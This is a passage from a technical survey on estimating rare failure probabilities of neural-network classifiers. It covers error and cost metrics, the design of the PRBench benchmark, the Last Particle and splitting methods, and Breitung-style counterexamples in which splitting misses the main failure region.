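Researchers often tune a method using reference values. Wu and Hilton applied a correction of the form $ax^c+b$ to each method's estimates, partly because their scoring rule cannot handle an estimate of zero. For each method and each distribution of text, they chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to bring the estimates as close as possible to the references. When scoring a token, they fitted the correction using only the other tokens' references. An engineer whose network has not been checked has no references to use for this fit.

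The correction may have affected the ranking. After it was applied, Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods beat a third method, which extrapolates from the model's activations. Parulekar and Liu scored the uncorrected estimates and found that the extrapolating method beat both in all three models. The correction may explain only part of this reversal, because the scoring rules also handled estimates of zero differently, and importance sampling often produced such estimates.

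The usual defence is to test on problems not used for tuning. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the eight text distributions and ran them on the other four only after fixing the designs. The results were qualitatively the same. This is good evidence that the designs carry over to new kinds of text, but weaker evidence about rarer events, because both sets of distributions were tested with the same models and the same range of probabilities.

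A stricter test would hold out the rarest cases. Researchers would choose all of the method's settings on problems with $p$ above $10^{-5}$, then run it unchanged on problems with $p$ near $10^{-8}$, whose references they had computed but not used for tuning. On a network as fast as Webb and colleagues' small image classifiers, a reference with a 10% error at $10^{-8}$ takes ten billion draws, or about 40 minutes. The test would measure how much accuracy the method loses when $p$ falls by three orders of magnitude. Success would justify some confidence at $10^{-9}$ on similar networks, but much less at $10^{-12}$, where a failure region too small to matter in any of the checked cases could account for most of $p$.

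## How to score accuracy against cost

Almost any estimator gets more accurate with more model calls, so its error and the compute it used mean little unless they are reported together. A comparison needs a measure of each, and the choice of either measure can change which method ranks first.

### Five measures of error

Suppose a benchmark runs a method many times on one problem with a known failure probability $p$, and each run returns an estimate $\hat p$. The benchmark could report:

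- relative bias, $\mathbb{E}[\hat p]/p - 1$, which compares the average estimate with the truth;
- relative error, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\hat p/p-1)^2]}$, which combines the bias with the spread between runs;
- log error, $\log_{10}\hat p - \log_{10} p$, which is 1 for an estimate ten times too high and −1 for one ten times too low;
- coverage, the share of runs in which the method's interval or bound holds;
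- the false-zero rate, the share of runs that return zero although $p$ is positive.

The table applies four of these measures to six methods at $p = 10^{-6}$. The last two rows assume an ideal version of the Last Particle method, which deletes one sample at a time. *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities* (Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2011) introduced this method and derived the exact distribution of its estimates.

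| Method | Relative bias | Relative error | Log error (root mean square) | False zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | −100% | 100% | infinite | 100% |
| Always returns $p/2$ | −50% | 50% | 0.30 | 0% |
| Always returns $2p$ | +100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0% |
| Crude Monte Carlo, 10,000 draws | 0% | 1,000% | infinite | 99% |
| Last Particle, 2 particles | 0% | 3,160% | 2.8 | 0% |
| Last Particle, 1,382 particles | 0% | 10% | 0.04 | 0% |

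An unbiased estimator can still give useless estimates. With two particles, a typical run returns about $5\times10^{-9}$, which is 200 times too low. The average is correct only because a few runs return values that are far too high.

Relative error cannot exceed 100% for an underestimate but has no limit for an overestimate. By this measure, a program that always returns zero has the same error as one that always returns twice the true value, and a smaller error than crude Monte Carlo with 10,000 draws.

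Some papers, including *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* in its linear test, average the absolute value $|\hat p/p-1|$ instead of the square. For an unbiased method, this average cannot exceed 200%, because underestimates contribute at most 100% and overestimates contribute an equal amount. Crude Monte Carlo with 10,000 draws scores 198% on this version and 1,000% on the squared version, so a paper has to specify which one it uses.

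Log error is the same whether an estimate is half the true value or double it, which suits probabilities that range over many orders of magnitude. But a single estimate of zero makes the average error infinite, so the same paper's ImageNet graphs leave out one setting of Webb and colleagues' method for MobileNet and the whole method for ResNet-18. The text explains both omissions, but someone who looked only at the graphs would miss the worst results.

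Replacing each zero with a small positive number avoids an infinite log error but makes the score depend on an arbitrary choice. If 5% of runs return zero at $p = 10^{-6}$, a replacement value of $10^{-9}$ adds 0.15 to the mean absolute $\log_{10}$ error, while $10^{-30}$ adds 1.2. Reporting the false-zero rate separately is simpler. For crude Monte Carlo with $n$ draws, this rate is about $e^{-np}$, or 37% when $n = 1/p$.

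Coverage depends on how the benchmark builds the interval. Benchmarks commonly repeat a method, say, 30 times and use the spread of the results. With 10,000 crude draws per run at $p = 10^{-6}$, there is a 74% chance that all 30 runs return zero, which gives an interval of zero width that misses the true value. Small error bars are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues warn in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that the relative variance of a rare-event estimator is often harder to estimate than the probability itself.

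### Why absolute error is uninformative

Every method in the table has a mean absolute error, the average of $|\hat p-p|$, of at most 0.000002, but this only reflects how small $p$ is. When a benchmark averages absolute errors over many inputs, the inputs with the largest failure probabilities dominate the result.

The MNIST experiment in *SCARCE*, the splitting method with a learned score, uses mean absolute error as its main measure. Wang, Dong and colleagues report that this error is 400 to 500 times lower for SCARCE than for ordinary splitting. The best version has an error of $1.14\times10^{-5}$ over 100 images with an average failure probability of about 0.004. A set of one image with $p = 0.4$ and 99 images with $p = 10^{-6}$ would have the same average. On that set, a program that estimated the first probability exactly and returned zero for the other 99 would have a mean absolute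 error of about $10^{-6}$, eleven times lower than SCARCE's. The failure probabilities of the actual images may be much less uneven, but the mean absolute error doesn't show whether they are.

The results table also lists the logarithm of this error, −4.94 for the best version. This is the logarithm of an average absolute error, not an average log error, and it has the same weakness.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also count false positives and false negatives, and these counts favour a different version from the one with the lowest mean absolute error. Of the five versions in the final test, the one with the highest error had the fewest false positives, 20 compared with 33 for the one with the lowest error. If a false positive is an image on which the method found failures but the reference run did not, some of the 20 may be correct, because the reference run used only a million draws per image.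 When $p = 10^{-6}$, a run of that size contains no failures 37% of the time.

### The cost of a 10% relative error

The fairest way to compare how many calls methods need is to fix the accuracy first. By the $100/p$ rule, crude Monte Carlo needs a hundred million calls to reach a relative error of 10% at $p = 10^{-6}$.

An ideal Last Particle run with $N$ particles has a relative variance (the square of its relative error) of about $\ln(1/p)/N$, or $13.8/N$ here. The same accuracy takes about 1,380 particles and 19,000 deletions. If replacing each deleted particle takes 50 moves, at one call per move, the total is about 950,000 calls, roughly a hundredth of what crude Monte Carlo needs.

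This calculation assumes that 50 moves make a replacement independent of the particle it came from, which may not be true on a real network. In the MNIST test described earlier, the estimates came close to the reference only with at least 500 of Webb and colleagues' random moves per stage. With 500 moves, the number of calls an ideal Last Particle run needs rises to 9.5 million. At about 5,200 moves, the advantage over crude Monte Carlo disappears.

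The table extends the calculation to other failure probabilities. For multi-level splitting, the calculation assumes that the method keeps a tenth of its samples at each level and that 1,000 moves make the samples independent.

| $p$ | Crude Monte Carlo | Last Particle, 50 moves | Last Particle, 1,000 moves | Multi-level splitting, 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 100,000 | 240,000 | 4.8 million | 8.1 million |
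| $10^{-4}$ | 1 million | 420,000 | 8.5 million | 14 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100 million | 950,000 | 19 million | 32 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 100 billion | 2.1 million | 43 million | 73 million |

Crude Monte Carlo needs the fewest calls when failures are common. Last Particle with 50 moves needs fewer once the failure probability $p$ falls below about $3\times10^{-4}$, and multi-level splitting with 1,000 moves does so only below about $4\times10^{-6}$. Crude Monte Carlo would therefore look best in a benchmark that tested only failure probabilities around one in a thousand, and worst in one that tested only $10^{-9}$.

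Comparing run times at unequal accuracy can make the slower method look faster. Webb and colleagues report that, on their collision network, splitting was several orders of magnitude faster than crude Monte Carlo for properties where failures are not rare. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, while ten billion crude draws took three minutes. But when the failure probability is $p = 0.01$, ten billion draws give a relative error of 0.01%, far more accuracy than necessary. A 10% error takes about 10,000 draws, as many as their splitting run makes before its first move. At equal accuracy, crude Monte Carlo would have been faster on these properties.

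### A claimed saving of four orders of magnitude

Tit and colleagues claim that the complexity of Last Particle is four orders of magnitude lower than that of Webb and colleagues' multi-level splitting, based on the number of calls per iteration. Multi-level splitting moves all of its samples at each level, so with 1,000 samples and 1,000 moves per sample it makes a million calls. Last Particle replaces one particle at a time, so with 50 moves it makes 50 calls, which is 20,000 times fewer.

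One level of Webb and colleagues' method reduces the remaining probability tenfold, while Last Particle with two particles takes 4.6 deletions on average to do the same. For a whole run at $p = 10^{-10}$, Webb and colleagues' method still uses about ten million calls, more than 4,000 times the 2,300 or so that Last Particle uses.

Most of this ratio comes from accuracy. At $p = 10^{-10}$, an ideal splitting run with 1,000 samples has a relative error of about 30%. In a two-particle run, the number of deletions $k$ has a mean and variance of $2\ln(1/p) = 46$, and $k/2$ is an unbiased estimate of $\ln(1/p)$. Its standard deviation is

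$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{23.0}{2}} \approx 3.4.$$

One standard deviation therefore changes the estimate of $p$ by a factor of 30. The formula that Tit and colleagues use for $\hat p$ is even less accurate on a log scale because it halves the estimate at each deletion. This raises the standard deviation of $\ln \hat p$ to 4.7, a factor of about 110, and puts the typical estimate near $10^{-14}$.

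Last Particle would need about 260 particles and 300,000 calls to match the 30% error, which is about 34 times fewer calls than splitting. Using 50 moves instead of 1,000 accounts for a factor of 20, and the algorithm itself accounts for a factor of only 1.7. In the ideal case, the factor of 1.7 is the same for every $p$. The factor of 20 is real only if 50 moves are enough, and the claim depends on that assumption.

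The comparison also misstates the older method's settings. Webb and colleagues mostly used 10,000 samples, not 1,000. Using 10,000 would make the ratio per iteration even larger, but it would also widen the gap in accuracy.

Two particles can still be a sensible choice for a threshold test. In Tit and colleagues' ideal test at a critical probability of $10^{-30}$, two particles needed at most 167 calls, and 20 needed at most 1,470. Someone checking a very robust network may not need the sharper distinction that 20 particles give. A fair comparison would then give multi-level splitting the settings that use the fewest calls to decide the same question with the same error rates. It would not compare the calls one method needs for an accurate estimate with those the other needs for a yes-or-no answer.

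### Work-normalised variance

Researchers on rare-event simulation have a standard way to combine accuracy and cost. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe it as multiplying an estimator's variance by its expected computing cost, because doubling the budget usually halves the variance. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) applies the same idea to relative variance, which Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe as the most common measure of accuracy for importance sampling. With cost in model calls, the measure is

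$$W = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}\times \mathbb{E}[\text{calls}].$$

Lower is better, and averaging independent runs to reach a relative error of $e$ takes about $W/e^2$ calls. For crude Monte Carlo, $W$ is approximately $1/p$, whatever the number of draws. For an ideal Last Particle run with many particles and $t$ moves per replacement, it is

$$W \approx \frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}\times tN\ln(1/p) = t\,(\ln p)^2.$$

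At $p = 10^{-6}$ and $t = 50$, these values are 1,000,000 and about 9,500. The large-$N$ formula fails with only two particles. The exact relative variance is then 999 and the average cost is about 1,380 calls, so $W$ is about 1.4 million. Averaging the estimates from many two-particle runs would therefore take more calls than crude Monte Carlo for the same accuracy. At $p = 10^{-10}$, it would take fewer calls than crude Monte Carlo, but almost 9,000 times as many as a run with many particles.

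A much better way to combine $r$ two-particle runs is to add up their deletions and apply the formula for one run with $2r$ particles. In the ideal case, this recovers all of the lost accuracy, because the total number of deletions has the same distribution as the number in that single larger run. A benchmark that averages repeated runs should therefore use the averaging rule that each method recommends, or it may measure the effect of the rule instead of the method's accuracy.

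$W$ also ignores bias, so the program that always returns $p/2$ has a $W$ of zero. Replacing the variance with the mean squared error fixes this, but then $W/e^2$ no longer gives the computation needed to reach a target error $e$, because more computation does not remove bias. In Wang, Dong and colleagues' language-model experiments, the estimates from one learned score stayed at about 0.7 times the reference value as the number of samples rose from 20,000 to 500,000.

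A benchmark also has to estimate $W$ from a limited number of runs. If 30 crude Monte Carlo runs all return zero, their sample variance is zero, so the estimate of $W$ is zero and the method seems perfect. Measuring each run's distance from the reference value instead avoids this mistake, but a few extreme runs can still dominate the result. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that comparing the efficiency of two estimators can take a huge number of runs, even when both have a well-controlled relative error.

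It is therefore better to plot relative error against calls at several budgets, as *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* does for its linear test. $W$ can then serve as a summary where the curves fall at the expected rate. The plot also shows bias, because a biased method's curve flattens out.

### What 100 draws per input can resolve

The same small set of draws can be enough to estimate one score but too few for another. *PRBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same 100 draws per test image to compute both average PR and ProbAcc, the share of images whose PR reaches a threshold.

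The random draws add very little error to the average PR. The PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10 classifies about 8,380 test images correctly, so 100 draws per image make about 838,000 draws in total. At an average PR of 99.63%, the standard error from these draws is less than 0.01 percentage points. This figure excludes uncertainty from the choice of test images and the randomness of training, which more draws per image would not reduce.

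ProbAcc requires a separate decision about each image, and 100 draws per image are too few for that. The formula in *PRBench* counts an image if its PR is at least 0.99, so at a tolerance of 0.01 an image passes with at most one failure in 100 draws. The paper's text instead describes a PR that "exceeds" the threshold, which would allow no failures. The table gives the chance of passing under each rule.

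| True PR | Should it pass? | Passes with at most one failure | Passes only with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Yes | 99.5% | 90% |
| 0.995 | Yes | 91% | 61% |
| 0.98 | No | 40% | 13% |
| 0.97 | No | 19% | 5% |
| 0.95 | No | 4% | 0.6% |

An image with a PR of 0.98 fails twice as often as the tolerance allows, but it passes 40% of the time under the published formula. Even an image with no failures in 100 draws could have a failure probability of up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

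Testing more images doesn't solve this, because the errors don't cancel out. Suppose network A has a PR of 1 on 90% of images and 0.98 on the rest, while network B has a PR of 1 on 92% and 0.95 on the rest. The true values of ProbAcc(0.01) are 90% and 92%. With 100 draws per image, the measured values would average 94.0% and 92.3%, so the worse network would rank first however large the test set.

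The leading results in *PRBench* are closer together than that. On the same dataset, ProbAcc(0.01) is 98.24% for a network trained with AT-PR, which adapts adversarial training to raise PR, and 98.22% for one trained with TRADES, a standard adversarial method. This difference of about two images is too small to rank the two methods, but the gap between these networks and the one with standard training, at 89.82%, is large enough to be convincing.

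With 600 draws per image, an image with a PR of 0.98 would pass less than 5% of the time. A benchmark could save calls by using 100 draws for most images and adding more only where the result is close to the threshold, as long as its error rates account for the repeated checks.

### Gradients, batches and wall-clock time

Model calls are a good main measure of computation because their number doesn't depend on the hardware. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* reports calls instead of running times because its experiments ran on different GPUs. But some calls take more computation than others.

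Computing a gradient requires a forward run through the network and then a backward run, which usually takes about twice as long as the forward one. Counting a gradient as three calls would therefore be at least as reasonable as counting it as two, as the paper does. A gradient method that needs 30% fewer calls than its rival when a gradient counts as two would need 5% more when it counts as three. The advantage of gradients at $p = 10^{-12}$ is probably too large for this to matter, but the choice could change closer results. If a benchmark publishes the numbers of forward runs and gradients separately, readers can apply their own weights.

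Counting moves is less reliable than counting calls, because a Langevin move uses one gradient while a Hamiltonian move can use several. In the paper's MNIST experiment, the Langevin and Hamiltonian versions both came close to the reference value with five moves per stage, and the Langevin version was slightly more efficient when measured by calls.

Wall-clock time also depends on how many calls a GPU can process at once. Crude Monte Carlo can process its draws in batches as large as memory allows, whereas Last Particle makes its moves one at a time. In Tit and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a run on MobileNet at radius 0.02 averaged 1,388 calls and 20.8 seconds, or about 15 milliseconds per call. At that speed, Last Particle would take about four hours to make the 950,000 calls it needs for a 10% error at $p = 10^{-6}$. If batching let the same GPU process 1,000 noisy pictures a second,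 crude Monte Carlo's hundred million calls would take 28 hours. Last Particle would then be only about seven times faster, although it makes about a hundred times fewer calls.

Doing hundreds of two-particle runs in parallel and adding up their deletions would make Last Particle much faster on a GPU. But each replacement would then start from the only other particle in its run, so the result would depend even more on whether the moves are sufficient.

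Converting calls into time at a fixed rate hides these differences. Wang, Dong and colleagues ran their methods on three kinds of machine, so they multiplied each method's average number of calls by $6.473\times10^{-4}$ seconds, the rate they had measured for ordinary splitting on one processor. The 432 seconds for the most accurate version of SCARCE is therefore just its 667,040 calls multiplied by that rate, and doesn't measure how long its encoder and learned score take. A useful timing comparison would run every method on the same machine, use the best batch size for each, and report the measured time alongside the number of calls.

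### Tuning and failed runs

Papers usually report only the computation used in their final runs. Wang, Dong and colleagues note that their query counts leave out the parameter search for the ordinary splitting method, and argue that including it would favour SCARCE further. But SCARCE also had a search, which tested 13 learned scores on 50 images. If each of those runs made about as many queries as the final ones, the search took more than 400 million queries, not counting the 50 million crude draws used for its reference values.

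Whether such a cost matters depends on how many inputs share it:

$$\text{cost per input} = \text{cost of one run} + \frac{\text{cost of tuning}}{\text{number of inputs}}.$$

A tuning search of 400 million queries adds four million queries per image if it is spread over the 100 images in the final test, about six times as many as the run uses. It adds only 4,000 per image if it is spread over 100,000 images. A benchmark should report tuning queries separately, so that someone with a single network and a handful of inputs can see how many queries the method would take in total.

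Failed runs need a similar rule. RoMA, the curve-fitting method, sometimes returns no number, and other methods can return zero or run out of time. If the average error includes only the runs that produced a usable number, failing on the hardest problems can improve a method's score. The method also appears to need fewer calls if the benchmark leaves out those made during failed runs. Average running times can mislead too. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that when running times vary widely, a method with an acceptable average may have little chance of finishing even one run within a fixed budget.

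A benchmark can handle all of these cases by reporting the share of runs that return an estimate within a factor of two of the true $p$ before a fixed budget runs out. Zeros, refusals and timeouts count as misses, so they need no arbitrary replacement value. At $p = 10^{-6}$, an ideal Last Particle run with 1,382 particles would almost always succeed if the budget were large enough, while a run with two particles would succeed about 5% of the time. A method that always returned 60% of the true value would get a perfect score, so the benchmark should report relative bias alongside this measure.

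## Test suites: what exists and what a comparison of estimators needs

A comparison of estimators needs a fixed set of test problems, and none exists yet. In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues released *PRBench*, which includes 229 trained networks, for ranking training methods by PR. Those networks could supply some of the problems, but a suite for estimators also needs problems whose failures are rare, isolated or hard to find.

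### What PRBench contains

The networks cover seven datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and five sets of photographs with between 10 and 200 classes. The ten architectures range from a four-layer network with 1.1 million parameters to a vision transformer with 307 million. The paper gives a total of 13 training methods, although the groups it describes add up to 12:

- Standard training uses undisturbed pictures.
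- Four risk-based methods train on random noise. Three of them add one draw of uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise to each picture. The fourth draws 20 perturbations per picture and minimises CVaR, the average loss over the worst of them.
- Six adversarial methods (PGD, TRADES, MART, ALP, CLP and KL-PGD) search for a damaging perturbation of each picture. They differ in the loss that guides the search and the loss that they then minimise. Zhang and colleagues added KL-PGD, which searches as TRADES does and trains as PGD does, to separate the two effects.
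- AT-PR, a hybrid from *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), runs several attacks on each picture and trains on the adversarial example that lies furthest from the decision boundary. That example should sit inside the largest region of failures, so correcting it should reduce the failure probability the most.

For each network, PRBench lists clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, average PR at four radii, ProbAcc at three tolerances, and training time. It also lists the generalisation error, which is robustness on the training images minus that on the test images.

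### Adversarial training usually gives the higher PR

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the methods that use perturbations trained at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR at 0.12 | Generalisation error of PR at 0.03 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 47.07% | 6.24 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 70.48% | 4.83 | 3 |
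| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 68.27% | 3.90 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 94.85% | 11.40 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 94.55% | 10.29 | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 94.72% | 7.28 | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 95.46% | 11.69 | 160 |

PGD training gives a PR only half a point higher than uniform-noise training at the training radius, but 24 points higher at a radius of 0.12. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally improves PR more than the risk-based methods, but lowers clean accuracy.

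The pattern has exceptions. AT-PR, which is designed to improve PR, has the highest value in every PR column of the full table. On MNIST at the largest radius, 0.45, the network trained on Laplace noise has a PR of 99.43% under uniform noise, higher than all six adversarial methods. Under Gaussian noise at that radius, it fails on 0.5% of draws, compared with almost 10% for the PGD network. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, training on Gaussian noise gives a higher PR than TRADES and MART at a radius of 0.12 (91.03%), and its clean accuracy is at least 13 points above theirs.

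From the overall pattern, Zhang and colleagues propose the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at PR. They add that the hypothesis does not make such methods obsolete, that it rests on their current evaluation setting, and that they want others to confirm or refute it.

A method from September 2026 is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues sample adversarial examples at random and give less weight to the most extreme ones. On two architectures and two datasets, this method has the highest PR at all four radii, ahead of PGD, TRADES, MART and AT-PR. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and a radius of 0.2, its PR is 67.12%, against 58.99% for PGD training, but its accuracy under the PGD attack is lower, at 17.26% against 24.04%. Some of its leads over the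 second-best method are a few tenths of a point, and the results table does not report the spread over repeated training runs. The method is a reweighted form of adversarial training, so it also supports the milder claim in *PRBench* that adversarial training is a good starting point for improving PR.

### The generalisation figures

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the risk-based methods generalise better, and they support this with a bound. For adversarial training on $n$ pictures over $T$ steps, the gap between the loss on new pictures and the loss on the training pictures is at most

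$$\frac1n+\frac{2L^2+nL\eta}{\beta(n-1)}\,T.$$

Here $L$ and $\beta$ limit how quickly the loss and its gradient change with the weights. The quantity $\eta$ comes from always choosing the worst perturbation, and it grows with the training radius. As $n$ increases, the $L^2$ term vanishes but the $\eta$ term approaches $L\eta T/\beta$. The bound for risk-based training lacks $\eta$. This difference is a plausible explanation of the pattern, but a higher upper bound does not prove that the actual gap is larger.

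The measured gaps cannot be differences between training and test PR. The PGD network has a PR of 99.63% on the test pictures at 0.03, so its PR on the training pictures can be at most 0.37 points higher, but the table gives a generalisation error of 11.40 points. Most likely, the generalisation error includes pictures that the network misclassifies without noise, while PR excludes them. Much of the gap could then be ordinary overfitting, in which a network classifies training pictures correctly more often than test pictures, and would reveal little about noise.

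The risk-based methods do not always have the smaller gap either. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the generalisation error at 0.03 is 3.65 points for ALP and 24.84 for uniform noise, although the ALP network's clean accuracy is only 43.68%.

### What the composite score rewards

PRBench also combines its metrics into one composite score. For each metric, the worst network gets 0, the best gets 1, and a network with value $v$ gets

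$$\frac{v-v_{\text{worst}}}{v_{\text{best}}-v_{\text{worst}}}.$$

The composite is a weighted sum of these values. The adversarial methods rank highest when the weights are equal and the results cover all datasets and architectures. Zhang and colleagues also show versions with other weights, since priorities differ between safety-critical systems and consumer products.

The calculation below shows how the formula behaves on the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 alone. It averages the seven metrics that Zhang and colleagues list: clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD, average PR, ProbAcc, two generalisation errors and training time. The last column repeats the calculation after removing AT-PR from the comparison.

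| Training | Composite | Composite without AT-PR |
|---|---|---|
| KL-PGD | 0.777 | 0.730 |
| MART | 0.735 | 0.694 |
| ALP | 0.724 | 0.668 |
| Uniform noise | 0.716 | 0.714 |
| PGD | 0.625 | 0.560 |
| Standard | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| AT-PR | 0.493 | – |

AT-PR has the best PR but ranks last, below standard training. Only two of the seven metrics measure PR. AT-PR has the worst values for both generalisation errors and for training time, so it scores zero on all three.

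The ranking also depends on which methods are included. Removing AT-PR moves uniform noise from fourth place to second and puts standard training ahead of PGD, although none of their results have changed. AT-PR takes 160 seconds per epoch, which made every other method look fast. Without it, CVaR is the slowest at 61 seconds, and the differences among the other methods count for more. A benchmark of estimators that used the same formula would have this problem whenever someone submitted a very slow or very inaccurate method.

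### Why PRBench does not rank estimators

PRBench measures every network with the same 100 crude Monte Carlo draws per image. It provides no reference values for competing estimators and sets no limit on their model calls. Its leaderboard also compares only networks. The December 2025 version lists 222 models, seven fewer than the paper does, and visitors can filter them by dataset, architecture and training method. The leaderboard invites contributions through GitHub, but its tables have no column for the estimator.

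An organiser could still use the networks to make a test problem by choosing a network, a picture and a noise distribution, computing a reference for the failure probability $p$ with a much larger run, and publishing the result. The hundred draws in PRBench could help the organiser choose by showing which pictures the networks often fail on, but they can't show how rare failures are on the others.

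### What a suite for estimators has to vary

The test problems should have failure probabilities $p$ ranging from about $10^{-2}$, where crude Monte Carlo is hard to beat, to $10^{-9}$ or lower, and should include some for which $p$ is proven to be zero. Choosing target probabilities first and adjusting the noise to reach each one covers this range better than using equally spaced noise levels. For a linear classifier under Gaussian noise, halving the noise takes $p$ from $10^{-3}$ to about $3\times10^{-10}$, so two neighbouring noise levels could skip six orders of magnitude.

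The same applies to comparisons between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. At a radius of 0.12, the standard ResNet-18 fails on about half of all draws and the PGD network on a twentieth. If an estimator did better on one network, that network's failure rate might be the reason. Giving each network its own noise level, so that both have $p = 10^{-6}$, would isolate the effect of training. Comparisons between architectures need the same adjustment. On CIFAR-10 at 0.12, the standard ResNet-18 has a PR of 47.07%, compared with 88.07% for the standard version of PRBench's largest vision transformer, which started from pre-trained weights.

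The number of inputs is harder to isolate, because a network for larger pictures differs in many other ways. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, use a construction that changes only the number of inputs. It takes a problem with $d$ Gaussian inputs $z_1,\dots,z_d$ and replaces each one with a sum of $s$ new inputs,

$$z_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt s}\sum_{j=(i-1)s+1}^{is}x_j.$$

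If the $x_j$ are independent standard Gaussian values, so are the $z_i$, and the failure probability is unchanged. With $s = 392$, a problem with two inputs becomes one with 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

The construction also allows a check without a reference value, because any systematic change in the estimates as inputs are added must come from the method's error. In a problem about two masses on springs, the average of 100 estimates from Kinnear and DiazDelaO's method fell from $2.38\times10^{-5}$ with two inputs to $2.20\times10^{-5}$ with 100. That difference is more than five standard errors, so the method has a small bias in at least one of the two versions. Their reference value, from ten million crude draws, has a standard error of about 6%, which is too large to detect such a bias reliably.

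However, only a few directions matter in the enlarged problem, so it may be easier than a problem with real images. Kinnear and DiazDelaO call it a controlled numerical device, and they also include a problem that has many inputs to begin with.

### How splitting can miss most of the failures

Splitting keeps the highest-scoring samples at each level, which works when the samples that are ahead early on are also the likeliest to reach failure. Breitung, a researcher in structural reliability, published counterexamples in 2019, and Kinnear and DiazDelaO restate two of them. The simpler one has two standard Gaussian inputs and fails when the smaller of two functions is zero or less:

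$$g_1(x_1)=\begin{cases}0.85-0.1x_1 & x_1\le3.5\\ 4-x_1 & x_1>3.5\end{cases}\qquad g_2(x_2)=\begin{cases}2.3-x_2 & x_2\le2\\ 0.5-0.1x_2 & x_2>2\end{cases}$$

The margin score is $-\min(g_1,g_2)$. It is continuous and made of flat pieces, so a small ReLU network can compute it exactly. Failure happens when $x_1\ge4$ or $x_2\ge5$, which gives

$$p\approx\Phi(-4)+\Phi(-5)=3.17\times10^{-5}+2.9\times10^{-7}=3.20\times10^{-5}.$$

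About 99% of the failures come from large values of $x_1$. But $g_1$ changes slowly at first and quickly later, while $g_2$ does the opposite. Samples with a moderately large $x_2$ are therefore ahead at the early levels but advance more slowly at later ones. The next table gives the exact share of the remaining probability on the $x_1$ side as the level rises.

| Probability of reaching the level | Share on the $x_1$ side |
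|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | about half |
| $10^{-2}$ | 1% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 7% |
| $10^{-4}$ | about half |
| $3.2\times10^{-5}$ (failure) | 99% |

At the second level, the $x_1$ side, which causes almost all the failures, holds only 1% of the probability. A run with 1,000 samples keeps 100 at this level, and on average one of them is on the $x_1$ side. With 300 samples, the number Webb and colleagues used for their largest network, about three runs in four would keep none on that side.

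All later samples are then copies of samples on the $x_2$ side. If their moves don't reach the $x_1$ side, the run ends with an estimate near $2.9\times10^{-7}$, about 110 times too low. Longer sequences of moves can correct the estimate in this example, because the two sides meet where both inputs are large. To cross over, a sample on the $x_2$ side has to reach an $x_1$ above 3.7, which has a probability of about one in 10,000. If a network's failure regions are completely separate, small moves may have no path between them.

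Repeated runs would reveal a problem of this kind only some of the time. Kinnear and DiazDelaO tested two methods related to splitting, running each 100 times on each of five problems. Sequential importance sampling (SIS) replaces the hard levels with a gradual penalty, and improved cross-entropy (iCE) adjusts an importance-sampling proposal in stages. The table compares them with niching importance sampling (NIS), which their paper introduces, on versions of the problems with about 100 inputs. Each entry gives the average estimate and, in brackets, the spread between runs relative to that average.

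| Problem | Reference $p$ | SIS | iCE | NIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breitung's two slopes | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $3.0\times10^{-5}$ (231%) | $2.7\times10^{-7}$ (24%) | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ (10%) |
| Breitung's "meatball" | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | $8.5\times10^{-6}$ (406%) | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ (995%) | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ (11%) |
| Two masses on springs | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ (310%) | $7.9\times10^{-6}$ (6%) | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ (12%) |
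| Vehicle suspension | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 0 | $1.3\times10^{-8}$ (382%) | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ (10%) |
| Portfolio losses | $1.8\times10^{-3}$ | $1.9\times10^{-3}$ (22%) | $1.8\times10^{-3}$ (6%) | $1.8\times10^{-3}$ (12%) |

On the two slopes, the average SIS estimate is nearly right, but the individual estimates form two groups, depending on whether a run found the main region. The average iCE estimate almost equals $\Phi(-5)$, the probability of the minor region alone.

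The masses-on-springs problem is the most worrying case for a benchmark because the 100 runs of iCE agree to within about 6%, yet their average is too low by a factor of three. The failure region consists of two separate sets, one about three times as probable as the other, and the average suggests that iCE usually found only the less probable one.

The 995% in the "meatball" row is the largest spread that 100 non-negative estimates can have. One run must have returned about $1.7\times10^{-4}$, fifteen times the reference, while the other 99 were close to zero by comparison. A benchmark with only 30 runs would probably have missed that run and recorded a small spread.

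### Searching for separate regions on purpose

NIS takes its name from "niching", a set of techniques that evolutionary algorithms use to find several optima instead of one. It works as follows:

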